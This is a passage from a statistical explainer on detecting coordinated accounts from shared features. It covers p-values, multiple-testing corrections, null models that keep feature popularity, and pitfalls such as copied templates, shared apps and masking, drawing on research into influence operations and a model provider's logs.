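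The investigator must also count *a* and *b* within the same universe as *N*. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 features each belong to only one account, including 30 of A's and 20 of B's, and the investigator deletes them during cleaning. This leaves 4,000 features, of which A and B have 20 each, and the p-value for four shared features falls to 2.1 × 10⁻⁶. If the investigator enters the old counts of 50 and 40 instead, the p-value rises to 0.0014.

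An investigator could make these choices to get the desired answer, so it is best to set the rules for them before calculating any p-values and to publish those rules with the results. *A practical guide to functional enrichment analysis* recommends that geneticists always report their universe, but a 2022 review cited by Bora and colleagues found the description inadequate in 95% of articles. For accounts, it would also help to give the p-value for the smallest defensible universe, because if the link is still significant there, the exact value of *N* hardly matters.

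### Why not just measure similarity?

Many studies of social media use simpler measures that don't require *N*. Pacheco and colleagues list several ways to score a link between two accounts, including the raw number of shared features, the Jaccard index and cosine similarity. The Jaccard index divides the overlap by the number of features that at least one of the accounts has. For features that an account either has or lacks, cosine similarity is the overlap divided by the square root of *a* × *b*.

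These measures can rank pairs in the wrong order. Compare our two accounts, the "light pair", with a "heavy pair" of very active accounts in the same universe of 10,000 features:

| | Light pair | Heavy pair |
|---|---|---|
| Features held | 50 and 40 | 1,000 and 1,000 |
| Expected overlap | 0.2 | 100 |
| Shared features | 4 | 100 |
| Jaccard index | 0.047 | 0.053 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.089 | 0.100 |
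| p-value | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.52 |

All three simple measures rank the heavy pair first, although it shares exactly as many features as chance predicts. For accounts of a given size, the measures rank pairs in the same order as the test, because they all rise with the overlap. *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets* (Mainali, Bewick and colleagues, 2017) uses the hypergeometric distribution to give a p-value to any Jaccard score. The simple measures become unreliable when an investigator applies a single cut-off to accounts of different sizes.

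This happens with real accounts too. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) studied public tweets from an influence operation in Cuba and compared two pairs of accounts, each with a hashtag cosine similarity of about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the more active pair. Under their null model, the typical similarity of two unrelated accounts rises from about 0.2 when each has used ten hashtags to more than 0.9 when each has used 500. Their test differs from the plain hypergeometric test because it weights rare hashtags more heavily and allows for popularity, but activity has the same effect. They conclude that the more active pair is not coordinated. That conclusion is too strong, because a high p-value means only that activity could explain the similarity, and two busy accounts with the same operator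 could easily produce a high p-value.

Accounts of unequal size cause a different problem, because the Jaccard index can be the same for two overlaps even when one is much less likely to happen by chance. *Assessing experimentally derived interactions in a small world* (Goldberg and Roth, 2003) compared yeast proteins by their interaction partners. It gives a hypothetical example of two pairs of proteins, with ten shared partners in each pair. In one pair, the proteins have 10 and 200 partners, and in the other they have 105 each. The Jaccard index is 0.05 for both pairs. But in the unequal pair, the protein with 10 partners shares all of them with the other protein, which is much less likely to happen by chance. With the 6,000 proteins in the paper's data, the hypergeometric p-value is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the unequal pair and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ for the equal one. A small, new account that reuses only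 material from a large one would look like the unequal pair.

Goldberg and Roth then ranked real protein pairs by four measures and checked which had been confirmed by more reliable experiments. The hypergeometric ranking generally did best. But *Handling Noise in Protein Interaction Networks* cites a review that found that the most versatile measures were the Jaccard index, cosine similarity and a measure closely related to cosine similarity, although none was the best at any particular task.

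Ranking pairs by p-value also has a weakness, because a p-value depends on both the strength of a connection and the amount of data. If the heavy pair shared 150 features instead of 100, its p-value would be about 9 × 10⁻⁸, far below that of the light pair. Yet its overlap would be only 1.5 times the expected value, compared with 20 times for the light pair, and a common interest could easily explain it. Mainali and colleagues therefore measure strength by an odds ratio, which divides B's odds of having a feature that A has by B's odds of having one that A lacks. Calculated directly from the two-by-two table, this ratio is about 24 for the light pair and 1.7 for the heavy pair with 150 shared features.

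Strength alone would also be misleading. If two accounts have two features each and share one, their overlap is 2,500 times the expected value, even though it rests on a single match. Bora and colleagues advise geneticists to first discard results that are not significant, then rank the rest by strength. An investigator could do the same with links between accounts and read the strongest first.

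## How strict must the threshold be when every pair is tested?

In the running example, one random pair in 22,600 shares four or more features. A match that close is strong evidence if the investigator already had a reason to compare the two accounts, but much weaker if the investigator compared every pair and picked the closest matches.

### How many pairs match by chance?

A set of *n* accounts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 accounts make 499,500 pairs and a million accounts make about 500 billion. Suppose none of the accounts are coordinated, and treat every pair as if it were the same size as A and B, with 50 and 40 features from a universe of 10,000. Multiplying the number of pairs by the p-value gives the number that chance alone should produce:

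| Shared features | p-value | Chance pairs among 1,000 accounts | Chance pairs among a million accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 0.017 | 8,500 | 8.5 billion |
| 4 or more | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 22 | 22 million |
| 5 or more | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.7 | 730,000 |
| 6 or more | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.02 | 19,000 |
| 9 or more | 2.2 × 10⁻¹³ | almost 0 | 0.1 |
| 10 or more | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | almost 0 | 0.001 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05 per pair, two shared features would be enough to link a pair of accounts, and the investigator would draw about 8,500 false links among 1,000 innocent accounts.

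Miccichè and Mantegna illustrate the problem with 100 experts who each guess at random, ten times, whether a price will rise or fall. Each expert has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is 99.6%.

### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So if each of 499,500 tests has at most a 0.05/499,500 chance of producing a false link, the chance of any false link is at most 0.05, even if the tests are not independent.

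The corrected threshold is about 10⁻⁷ for 1,000 accounts, so a pair like A and B needs six shared features to pass. For a million accounts, the threshold is about 10⁻¹³, and the same pair needs ten. A pair that passes is called a *validated link*.

Testing a thousand times as many accounts therefore requires only four more shared features, because each extra one divides the p-value by between 30 and 80. However, small accounts may have too few features to pass. If two accounts have three features each and share all three, their p-value is 6 × 10⁻¹², which is low enough among 1,000 accounts but not among a million, so the test can never link two such accounts in the larger set. An investigator can remove accounts that are too small to pass before counting the tests, as long as the choice depends only on how many features each account has and not on its overlaps with other accounts.

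Starting from a known account also makes the threshold less strict. If the investigator has already caught account A and compares it with the other 999, the threshold for those 999 tests is 5 × 10⁻⁵, and four shared features are enough to meet it. Among a million accounts, six are enough. But the investigator has to choose A before looking at the overlaps.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Bonferroni guards against even one false link, which may be stricter than necessary when there are thousands of real ones. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed instead limiting the *false discovery rate*, which here is the expected share of validated links that are false, counted as zero if no links are validated. One intended use was screening, such as testing many chemicals for potential drugs, where a few false leads are tolerable but too many would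 burden the next stage.

To hold the rate at 5% over *m* tests, the investigator follows these steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value in position *i* a threshold of *i* × 0.05/*m*.
3. Find the last position where the p-value is no larger than its threshold.
4. Validate that pair and every pair above it in the list.

Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, sets an exercise with five p-values that shows why the third step matters:

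| Position | p-value | Threshold | Within threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.01 | No |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.02 | No |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.720 | 0.05 | No |

The last p-value within its threshold is the third, so the procedure validates the first three results, although the first two p-values exceed their own thresholds. The reasoning is that five tests with a threshold of 0.03 should produce at most 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 false results on average, which is 5% of the three that passed. Bonferroni would use a threshold of 0.01 for all five and validate none.

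Benjamini and Hochberg's example was a trial of two heart attack treatments with 15 comparisons. Three differences were significant under the Bonferroni correction, and their procedure added a fourth, the difference in deaths.

In the running example with 1,000 accounts, chance should produce about 22 pairs with four or more shared features. Under the procedure, four shared features are enough once at least 443 pairs have four or more, because 22 is 5% of 443. A campaign of 31 accounts in which every pair shares four features contains 465 pairs, so the procedure would validate them all, while Bonferroni would validate none.

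The 22 or so chance pairs would also pass, since their p-values are just as small. They would make up less than 5% of all the links, as intended. But if this were the only campaign, nearly every link outside the group of 31 would be false. The 5% describes the whole list, so an investigator should not apply it to an isolated pair at the edge of the network.

### What if the tests are not independent?

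Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. Overlaps between accounts are not fully independent, even under the null model. The overlap of A and B is independent of the overlap of A and C, because B and C each draw their features at random, regardless of which features A has. But if B and C both share most of A's features, they must also share many with each other.

In real data, even two pairs that share one account are dependent. If account A uses many popular phrases, its overlaps with B, C and every other account tend to be larger.

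Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved that the procedure also works under a certain kind of positive dependence. Roughly, a small p-value for an uncoordinated pair must not make the other p-values tend to be larger. Overlaps can break this condition because the more features accounts A and B share, the fewer distinct features they have between them, and the less likely a third account is to share a feature with either.

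The procedure may still control the false discovery rate when the condition fails. Benjamini and Yekutieli mention a similar case, comparing the averages of every pair of groups, where the condition fails but the rate stayed under control in simulations. Those simulations used normally distributed data, so they are only indirect evidence about overlaps.

Correlation between tests can push the procedure's false discovery rate above the stated rate, even when the data are normally distributed and the tests are two-sided. Many statisticians had believed this was impossible. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, credits Dobriban with the first counterexample and shows that the excess can occur at every stated rate. With a stated rate of 5%, the worst case is at least 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided tests. Lei built these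 cases to be bad, and the excess may be smaller in real data.

A more practical concern is that the false discovery rate is an average over imagined repetitions, whereas an investigator has only one set of accounts. According to *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (2026), earlier research found that weak dependence mainly changes how much the share of links that are false varies around its average. This variation can be large. Another of Hemerik's exercises implies that, with a rate of 5%, the chance that at least half of the links are false may be as high as 10%.

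Benjamini and Yekutieli also offer a version that works under any dependence. It divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*, which is 13.7 for the pairs among 1,000 accounts and 27.5 for those among a million. The table shows how many of the 499,500 pairs must reach a given overlap before each method validates them:

| Shared features | Bonferroni | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
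|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | never | 443 | 6,058 |
| 5 or more | never | 15 | 201 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The campaign of 31 accounts would have far fewer than 6,058 pairs. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version is stricter than Bonferroni until at least 14 pairs pass. Bonferroni also allows any dependence, so the Benjamini-Yekutieli version is useful only when there are many links to find. Benjamini and Yekutieli say their correction is very often unnecessary.

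Dependence matters less when an investigator starts from one known account. Under the null model, that account's overlaps with the other accounts are independent of one another, so the original proof applies.

### Do pairs that share nothing count as tests?

Most pairs of accounts have no features in common, and researchers have been inconsistent about whether to include these pairs when counting the number of tests. Miccichè and Mantegna count only pairs with something in common. *Core of communities in bipartite networks* (Bongiorno, London and colleagues, 2017), which Miccichè and Mantegna also co-authored, counts every pair.

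Counting every pair is correct here, because the p-values describe all random pairs, including those that share nothing. The investigator would have linked any of these pairs if they had overlapped enough, so each was a chance for a false link.

The difference is large in sparse data. Tumminello and colleagues studied 89,605 films, which make about 4.01 billion pairs, but only 2.9 million pairs had an actor in common. Counting only those pairs would make the Bonferroni threshold almost 1,400 times as lenient. At a nominal level of 0.01, the method could then produce up to 14 false links on average, whereas the correct count, which includes every pair, keeps the average at or below 0.01.

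An investigator can count the pairs that share nothing without computing anything for them, because their p-value is always 1. The usual tool is an index that lists the accounts that have each feature. A program goes through the lists and adds one to a pair's total each time both accounts appear in the same list. It therefore finds the overlap of every pair that shares a feature without processing the other pairs. In the running example with 1,000 accounts, it would make about 100,000 additions and find about 91,000 overlapping pairs out of 499,500.

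The amount of computation depends mostly on the popular features. A link that ten accounts have posted adds 45 pairs, but a phrase that 100,000 accounts have used adds 5 billion. An investigator can avoid this by using only the rarer features to find candidate pairs, then counting all the features each pair shares. This misses pairs that share only popular features. The skipped pairs still count toward the number of tests.

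The program can also look up the required overlap instead of calculating a p-value for every candidate. With a fixed universe and threshold, that overlap depends only on the sizes of the two accounts, so the program needs to calculate it only once for each combination of sizes.

### Validated links between genomes and films

Tumminello and colleagues coined the term *statistically validated network* for the links that survive these corrections. Their data came from biology, finance and film, so their results show how the thresholds behave but not how well the method would find coordinated accounts.

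In the biological data, the "accounts" were the genomes of 66 organisms and the features were 4,873 families of related genes. Every pair of genomes shared at least one family, so a network based on any overlap linked all 2,145 pairs. Because some families were more common than others, Tumminello and colleagues sorted them into 64 sets by the number of genomes that had them and tested each pair separately in each set. With 137,280 tests, the Bonferroni threshold at a significance level of 0.01 was 7.3 × 10⁻⁸.

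The Bonferroni network had 216 links between 58 organisms, in seven separate groups that matched their evolutionary descent. With the false discovery rate procedure, the network had 369 links and included all 66 organisms. The extra links connected the groups, but the groups were still recognisable.

The film data covered 1990 to 2008 and 412,143 actors, with a link between two films if they shared more actors than chance would explain:

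| Network | Films with a link | Links | Films in the largest connected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any shared actor | 78,686 | 2,902,060 | 77,193 |
| False discovery rate | 37,429 | 205,553 | 30,934 |
| Bonferroni | 12,850 | 29,281 | 1,627 |

The Bonferroni correction kept 1% of the original links, and the false discovery rate procedure kept 7%. Almost every film in the unfiltered network belonged to one group, while the largest group in the Bonferroni network had 13% of its films. The groups Tumminello and colleagues found in the validated networks were largely consistent in country, language and genre.

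Actors had appeared in anywhere from 1 to 247 films, and Tumminello and colleagues had too few data to sort them by popularity the way they had sorted the gene families. They therefore used the plain hypergeometric test for these networks and acknowledged that it would let some false links through.

As a check, they randomly rewired the connections in each dataset, for example between actors and films, and ran the test again. The Bonferroni network was empty in all three datasets, as it should be if the threshold keeps out random matches. A model provider could run the same check on its own account-feature table. But rewiring also removes the innocent reasons for an overlap, such as a shared language or employer, so an empty network after rewiring does not show that the links in the real data come from coordination.

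Strict thresholds can also miss real links. Bongiorno and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 2,500 items in 50 known groups, moving between 30% and 90% of the connections to random places. As that share rose, both validated networks lost links and more items became isolated. The pairs still grouped together were nearly always correct, until the networks had no links left.

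## What goes wrong when features are unequally common or travel together?

The hypergeometric test assumes that every feature is equally likely to appear and that having one feature makes no other more likely. Honest accounts break both assumptions, because strangers use the same stock phrases and one copied text can give two people half a dozen matching features at once. Either way, the p-value is too small. The Bonferroni correction cannot fix this, because it adjusts only for the number of p-values and assumes each one is correct.

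### Popular features inflate the overlap

In the running example, accounts A and B have 50 and 40 of 10,000 features, so their expected overlap under the test is 0.2 features. But if some features are popular, both accounts are more likely to have those, so they will share more than 0.2 features on average.

Catalano and Mantegna (2026), in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, derive a formula for the size of this effect. Write *k* for the popularity of a feature (the number of accounts that have it) and *L* for the total number of marks in the account-feature table. If accounts pick features in proportion to their popularity, an account with *a* features has a given feature with probability of about *ak*/*L*. For an account with *b* features, it is *bk*/*L*. If the two choose independently, the chance that both have the feature is the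 product, *abk*²/*L*². Adding this up over all *N* features gives the expected overlap:

expected overlap ≈ (*ab*/*L*²) × (sum of *k*² over all features)

*L* is *N* times the mean popularity, and the sum is *N* times the mean of *k*², so this becomes:

expected overlap ≈ (*ab*/*N*) × (mean of *k*²) ÷ (mean of *k*)²

The mean of *k*² equals the squared mean plus the variance. The last step is therefore:

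expected overlap ≈ (*ab*/*N*) × (1 + ρ), where ρ = (variance of *k*) ÷ (mean of *k*)²

If all features are equally popular, ρ is 0 and the formula gives the usual *ab*/*N*.

Suppose ρ is 9, which does not take an extreme table. If 100 of the 10,000 features account for 31% of all the marks and the others are equally rare, ρ is already about 9. The expected overlap of A and B then rises from 0.2 to 2. The Poisson distribution, which describes how many of a large number of unlikely events happen, gives approximate p-values for this new expectation:

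| Shared features | p-value from the hypergeometric test | Approximate p-value with ρ = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.14 |
| 6 or more | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.017 |
| 9 or more | 2.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.00024 |

Among 1,000 accounts, six shared features are enough to pass the Bonferroni threshold of 10⁻⁷. But with ρ = 9, about 8,300 of the 499,500 pairs would share that many by chance, and the investigator would validate them all. A pair like A and B would really need 14.

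The error is also larger for more active accounts. The test underestimates the expected overlap by ρ*ab*/*N*, while the standard deviation is only about √(*ab*/*N*), so the error is roughly ρ√(*ab*/*N*) standard deviations. For A and B, that is 4 standard deviations. For two accounts with 1,000 features each, a ρ of just 0.4 produces the same error.

In *A novel independence test for somatic alterations in cancer*, Canisius, Martens and Wessels (2016) looked for pairs of genes that are altered in the same tumours more often than expected by chance. Genes correspond to accounts and tumours to features, so a tumour with many altered genes is like a popular phrase. In data on 3,386 tumours, a binomial test that ignored differences in how many altered genes each tumour had found 21,627 significant pairs, almost a third of those tested. A test that allowed for these differences found none at a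 false discovery rate of 1%, and one at 3%.

Canisius and colleagues also simulated tumours in which no genes were connected. The simple test falsely flagged most pairs even at very strict thresholds, but only when some tumours had far more alterations than others. They found the same fault in Fisher's exact test, which is another name for the hypergeometric test. Their own test avoided these errors and still detected the connections they added to the simulation.

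### Null models that keep popularity

Several null models are available, and they differ mainly in what they hold fixed:

| Null model | Number of features per account | Popularity of each feature | Source of the p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypergeometric | exact | ignored | a formula |
| Bipartite partial configuration model | correct on average | ignored | a formula |
| Bipartite configuration model | correct on average | correct on average | fitted probabilities and a formula |
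| Random rewiring | exact | exact | many shuffled tables |
| Popularity bands | exact within each band | roughly equal within each band | the hypergeometric formula, once per band |

Random rewiring is the most direct method. It is usually done with an algorithm called Curveball, which Carstens, Berger and Strona (2018) describe in *A unifying framework for fast randomization of ecological networks*. The program picks two accounts at random and sets aside the features they share. It pools the rest and redistributes them at random, so that each account ends up with as many features as before. Each feature's popularity also stays the same, because features only move between accounts. After many of these swaps, the program records the overlap of every pair of accounts and starts on another table. A pair's p-value is the share of shuffled tables in which the two accounts overlap at least as much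 as they do in the real data.

Rewiring needs a lot of computing to reach small p-values. Catalano and Mantegna generate at least as many tables as the number of tests divided by the significance level. Testing every pair of accounts at a level of 0.05 would take about 10 million tables for 1,000 accounts and about 10 trillion for a million accounts.

The bipartite configuration model avoids the shuffling. It gives each account a number *x* and each feature a number *y*, and sets the probability that the account has the feature to *xy*/(1 + *xy*). A program adjusts these numbers until the expected total for every account and every feature matches the real one. The overlap of two accounts is then a count of independent events with different probabilities, and its distribution has a known formula. *Inferring monopartite projections of bipartite networks* (2016) applied this approach to networks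 of shared features. Neal and colleagues calculated a million such probabilities in 0.026 seconds. In a small example with 30 authors and 75 articles, a test of this kind took 0.039 seconds and rewiring took 13 seconds (Neal, *Backbone 3.0*, 2026).

The faster model is less able to detect real links because it fixes totals only on average. An account has more features in some imagined tables than in others, so overlaps vary more and a real link stands out less. In Neal and colleagues' example of cities that share firms, Milan and Paris had 26 firms in common out of 100, which gave a p-value of 0.0033 with rewiring and 0.0275 with the faster model. Relaxing the faster model's significance level from 0.05 to 0.12 brought its network closest to the one from rewiring. Neal and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests in that comparison, so the same adjustment may not work at a threshold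 of 10⁻⁷.

The partial configuration model does not correct for some features being more common than others. It uses the same expected overlap as the hypergeometric test, *ab*/*N*, and differs only in letting the account totals vary. For four shared features in the running example, it gives 5.7 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ from the hypergeometric test.

Testing within popularity bands, as Tumminello and colleagues did for gene families, distinguishes shared rare features from shared popular ones, which rewiring does not. In the table with 100 popular features and 9,900 rare ones, suppose A has 15 popular and 35 rare features while B has 12 and 28. If the two accounts share six popular features, the hypergeometric test within the popular band gives a p-value of 0.0023. If they share six rare ones, the test within the rare band gives 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The plain test gives 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ in both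 cases.

Rewiring and the configuration model also give the same value in both cases, about 0.017, because they use only the total number of shared features. They would prevent a false link based on six stock phrases but miss a pair that shares six rare misspellings. An investigator can avoid this by giving rare features more weight, as Silva and colleagues do.

Each band adds another test for every pair, which makes the Bonferroni threshold stricter, and narrow bands may contain too few features for a test to detect anything. Two or three broad bands are probably better for a sparse account-feature table than the 64 used in the genome study.

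### How far does the plain test stray from rewiring?

Catalano and Mantegna compared the faster null models with rewiring on three datasets, at a significance level of 0.05 with the Bonferroni correction. In the table below, precision is the share of a method's validated links that rewiring also validated, and recall is the share of rewiring's links that the method found.

| | Genomes | Trade | Recipes |
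|---|---|---|---|
| In place of accounts | 66 organisms | 226 countries | 508 ingredients |
| In place of features | 4,873 gene families | 1,348 products | 4,454 recipes |
| ρ | 0.867 | 0.264 | 0.021 |
| Links from rewiring | 882 | 672 | 373 |
| Links from the hypergeometric test | 2,067 | 1,532 | 293 |
| Hypergeometric precision | 0.427 | 0.439 | 1.00 |
| Hypergeometric recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.785 |
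| Configuration model precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Configuration model recall | 0.685 | 0.433 | 0.611 |

In the genome data, the hypergeometric test linked 96% of possible pairs, so it was almost useless as a filter. Tumminello and colleagues had validated only 216 links in the same data, using popularity bands and a stricter threshold.

Catalano and Mantegna explain most of these differences by the mean and variance of the overlap under each null model. In the genome and trade data, the hypergeometric test has about the right variance but too low a mean, so ordinary overlaps look exceptional and the test validates too many links. The configuration model has a more accurate mean but too large a variance, so real excesses look more ordinary and the model validates too few links.

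The results differ for the recipe data because ρ is close to zero. All the faster models estimate a slightly too high mean there and therefore miss links, probably because a recipe has only about six ingredients, so each one leaves less room for the others. The hypergeometric test misses the fewest links because its variance is again close to that of rewiring. Catalano and Mantegna cannot fully explain why its variance is accurate in all three datasets.

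They also tried a hybrid that takes its mean from the configuration model and its variance from the hypergeometric test. Its precision was 1.00, 0.867 and 1.00, and its recall was 0.863, 0.969 and 0.780. These results support their explanation, though they present the hybrid only as a proof of concept.

These figures measure agreement with rewiring, which is itself only a null model. A precision of 0.427 means that rewiring does not support about 57% of the links, but those links are not necessarily false. In ecology, *Difficulties in benchmarking ecological null models* argues that a benchmark can favour whichever method most resembles the one that produced the test data. The configuration model has a similar advantage here because it aims to preserve the same totals as rewiring.

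A bigger limitation here is that none of the datasets concerns accounts, either in a provider's logs or on a social platform. The tables were also much fuller than a table of rare phrases would be, with 26% of cells filled for genomes, 10.8% for trade and 1.15% for recipes, compared with about 0.45% in the running example. The recipe table comes closest, but it included only recipes with five main ingredients and up to four very common ones, such as salt and water, so its "features" were almost equally popular. An account-feature table would probably be both sparse and very uneven, a combination that none of the three datasets has.

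The ρ formula also requires the probability *ak*/*L* to stay below 1. It exceeds 1 when, for example, an account has twice the average number of features and more than half of all accounts have the feature in question. This happened for 12% of the combinations in the genome data and none in the recipe data. A provider that removes near-universal phrases during cleaning should have little trouble with this.

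Neal and colleagues ran simulations that come closer to the uneven popularity of real phrases. They used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between the links found by the hypergeometric test and those found by rewiring. The index averaged 0.863 when popularity followed a bell curve, but only 0.186 when a few features were popular and most were rare. Neal now advises against using the hypergeometric test on networks of this kind at all.

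That advice is sound for final decisions, but the test can still be useful as a first filter. In both of the uneven datasets that Catalano and Mantegna studied, it found every link that rewiring found. Because the test takes little compute, an investigator could run it on all pairs and then check the pairs that pass with bands or the configuration model, as long as the threshold still reflects the total number of pairs.

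### One copied text can look like many matches

Suppose ten of 1,000 accounts copy the same public prompt template, which contains six rare strings. Each of the 45 pairs of these accounts then shares at least six features. If the accounts are about the size of A and B, each pair has a p-value of at most 3.9 × 10⁻⁸, which falls below the Bonferroni threshold. The investigator would see a tight group of ten accounts whose only connection is that their owners found the same web page.

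None of the null models that keep popularity solves this problem. Each string has a popularity of only ten, so ρ hardly changes. Rewiring also scatters the six strings separately across the table, as if each account had come across them one at a time. The test therefore counts each person's single decision to copy the template as six separate decisions.

Popularity changes the mean of the overlap, whereas bundles of features mainly change its spread. Suppose all 10,000 features come in bundles of five, and each account has either all of a bundle or none of it. There are then 2,000 bundles, of which A has ten and B has eight. The expected overlap is still 0.2 features, but the variance is about five times as large because the overlap can only be a multiple of five. About one random pair in 25 shares at least one bundle, and so at least five features. The hypergeometric test gives a probability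 of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ for an overlap that large, which is too small by a factor of about 26,000.

The simplest remedy is to merge linked features into one before counting. If the investigator treats the template's six strings as a single feature, A and B have 45 and 35 features and share one, which gives a p-value of 0.15. Merging also works for overlapping five-word sequences from one copied sentence.

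In genetics, one rearrangement of a patient's DNA can alter two genes at once. In *Pan-neuroblastoma analysis reveals age- and signature-associated driver alterations*, researchers therefore left out any patient in whom a single rearrangement connected the two alterations when they ran Fisher's exact test on a pair. The equivalent for accounts is to ignore a shared feature if there is evidence that both accounts took it from the same public source.

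An investigator still has to decide which features belong together. One option is to compare features instead of accounts, and group those that nearly always appear in the same accounts. This is dangerous because the phrases an operator uses across a campaign also appear in the same accounts. Merging them would reduce the evidence against the campaign to a single match.

A safer rule is to merge features that appear in the same message. Six strings in one prompt then count as one piece of evidence, but strings that two accounts used in separate requests on different days still count separately. A provider can apply this rule because it has the individual requests, and a researcher can apply it to public posts.

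Even this rule has a drawback. After merging, a campaign that sends one fixed prompt from thousands of accounts, as in the Alibaba case, would have an overlap of one. The overlap count cannot distinguish such a campaign from thousands of people who copied a public prompt. The provider would have to check whether the prompt is publicly available and whether the accounts share other things, such as payment details. Operators can also create this ambiguity on purpose by building their prompts from popular templates.

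### Shared applications, classes and news events

Accounts can share many features without copying a particular text if something outside them influences what they all do. The Backfire Trump accounts on Twitter formed a group for this reason. In a provider's logs, the users of a writing tool or a customer service program could form a group in the same way, because the app may add the same instructions to every request they make.

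Resellers are a harder case because the accounts in a reseller's pool really do share an operator. If the reseller adds its own text to every request, those accounts will have large overlaps, but misuse by one customer is not evidence against the others.

If 30 students in a class receive the same assignment and the same list of suggested prompts, their accounts form 435 pairs that share many features, even though the students are doing nothing wrong. If they also share a university network, adding IP addresses as features would strengthen the false impression that they are misusing the model together.

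Two accounts can share many features because their users follow the same news event, even if those users have never met. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 features are names, phrases and links related to one event. A and B both follow it closely, with 30 and 24 of their features among those 500. By chance, they should share about 1.44 features related to the event and 0.03 others. Accounting for the event, the p-value for six shared features is about 0.004, compared with 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ from the plain test. Correcting for overall popularity may not help much, because the event's features are still rare if only a few dozen accounts in the table follow it.

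One remedy is to group accounts by language, topic or application and shuffle features only between accounts in the same group. The shuffled tables then preserve whatever the group has in common, so a pair stands out only if it shares more than other pairs in the group. Canisius and colleagues applied the same principle by testing each type of cancer separately. They also compared only genes on different chromosomes, since one event can affect neighbouring genes together.

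Groups should reflect something the investigator knows independently of the overlaps, such as the language of the prompts or the application that sent them. Each group also needs enough accounts, because there is almost nothing to shuffle in a group of three.

When researchers can't define such groups, they can compare the suspected accounts with ordinary accounts in the same circumstances. A dispute over Twitter data shows how much this comparison matters. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined accounts that Twitter had attributed to state influence operations, and reported that operations from thirteen states had interacted intentionally and strategically. It described Cuba's coordination with Venezuela and Russia's with Iran in detail.

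Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, checked the claim with data on 26 campaigns and a control group of ordinary users who had discussed the same topics over the same period. For each pair of states, they measured how similar the operations' accounts were, for example in the links and hashtags they used, and how often they replied to or retweeted each other. They then tested whether these values were higher than among the corresponding control users.

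Simply adding up the activity for each state made Russia, China and Iran seem to coordinate, and made Qatar's operation seem to coordinate with one run from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. But none of the 197 comparisons with control users was significant. For Qatar and the Egyptian-Emirati operation, the p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies.

The states may still have worked together in ways these data do not show. Pantè and colleagues had control users for only some of the documented operations, and they acknowledge that choosing those users by hashtag could make the comparison too broad or too narrow. But if ordinary people interested in the same subjects are just as similar, the similarity is not evidence of coordination. A provider could similarly compare suspected accounts with long-standing customers who use the same language and product.

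### When a campaign hides itself

Null models that preserve popularity usually measure it in the same table that contains the campaign, so a campaign with enough accounts makes its own features look common. This weakness is called masking.

A campaign can become harder to detect as it adds accounts, because its shared features become more common in the table. Suppose a table has 1,000 accounts averaging 45 features each, and all the accounts in one campaign share the same six features. If the campaign has 20 accounts, the null model gives an average account a 2% chance of having each of the six. A pair of campaign accounts then has a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which passes the Bonferroni threshold. If the campaign has 200 accounts, that chance is 20%, and a random pair would share each of the six about 4% of the time. The p-value rises to roughly 2 × 10⁻⁶, and no pair passes.

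The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less vulnerable to masking, because a large campaign contains many pairs. The 200 accounts form 19,900 pairs, which raises the threshold to about 0.002, so the procedure would validate every pair. In this example, masking causes the procedure to fail only when the campaign makes up roughly two thirds of the table.

A campaign is unlikely to reach that share of a large provider's customers. In a table of a million accounts, even a pool of 5,000 would barely affect how common its features are. The risk is much greater in a smaller table, such as one built by searching for a phrase the campaign uses. Shuffling within groups also increases the risk, because a campaign that makes up little of a provider's traffic may make up most of one application's.

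Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, found a closely related problem in public posts from 26 known influence operations. They tested timing instead of the number of shared features, measuring how soon one account acted on a post, link or hashtag after another had. One of their null models allowed for viral content by replacing the time of each action with one picked at random from all the times at which anyone in the data had acted on the same item.

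Many links and posts in the data had only two users. When each user had acted only once, the null model could draw only from the two times being tested, so the p-value was always 1. Tests using this null model detected no signal in half of the 199 combinations of operation and action type.

A more lenient null model, which kept only each account's period of activity, recovered the operations better, with a median score of 0.40 on a scale that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.18 for the model that allowed for viral content. But it made ordinary accounts look more synchronised than they should. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that its success came partly from the way the datasets were built, since the control accounts had at most 100 posts each from selected dates.

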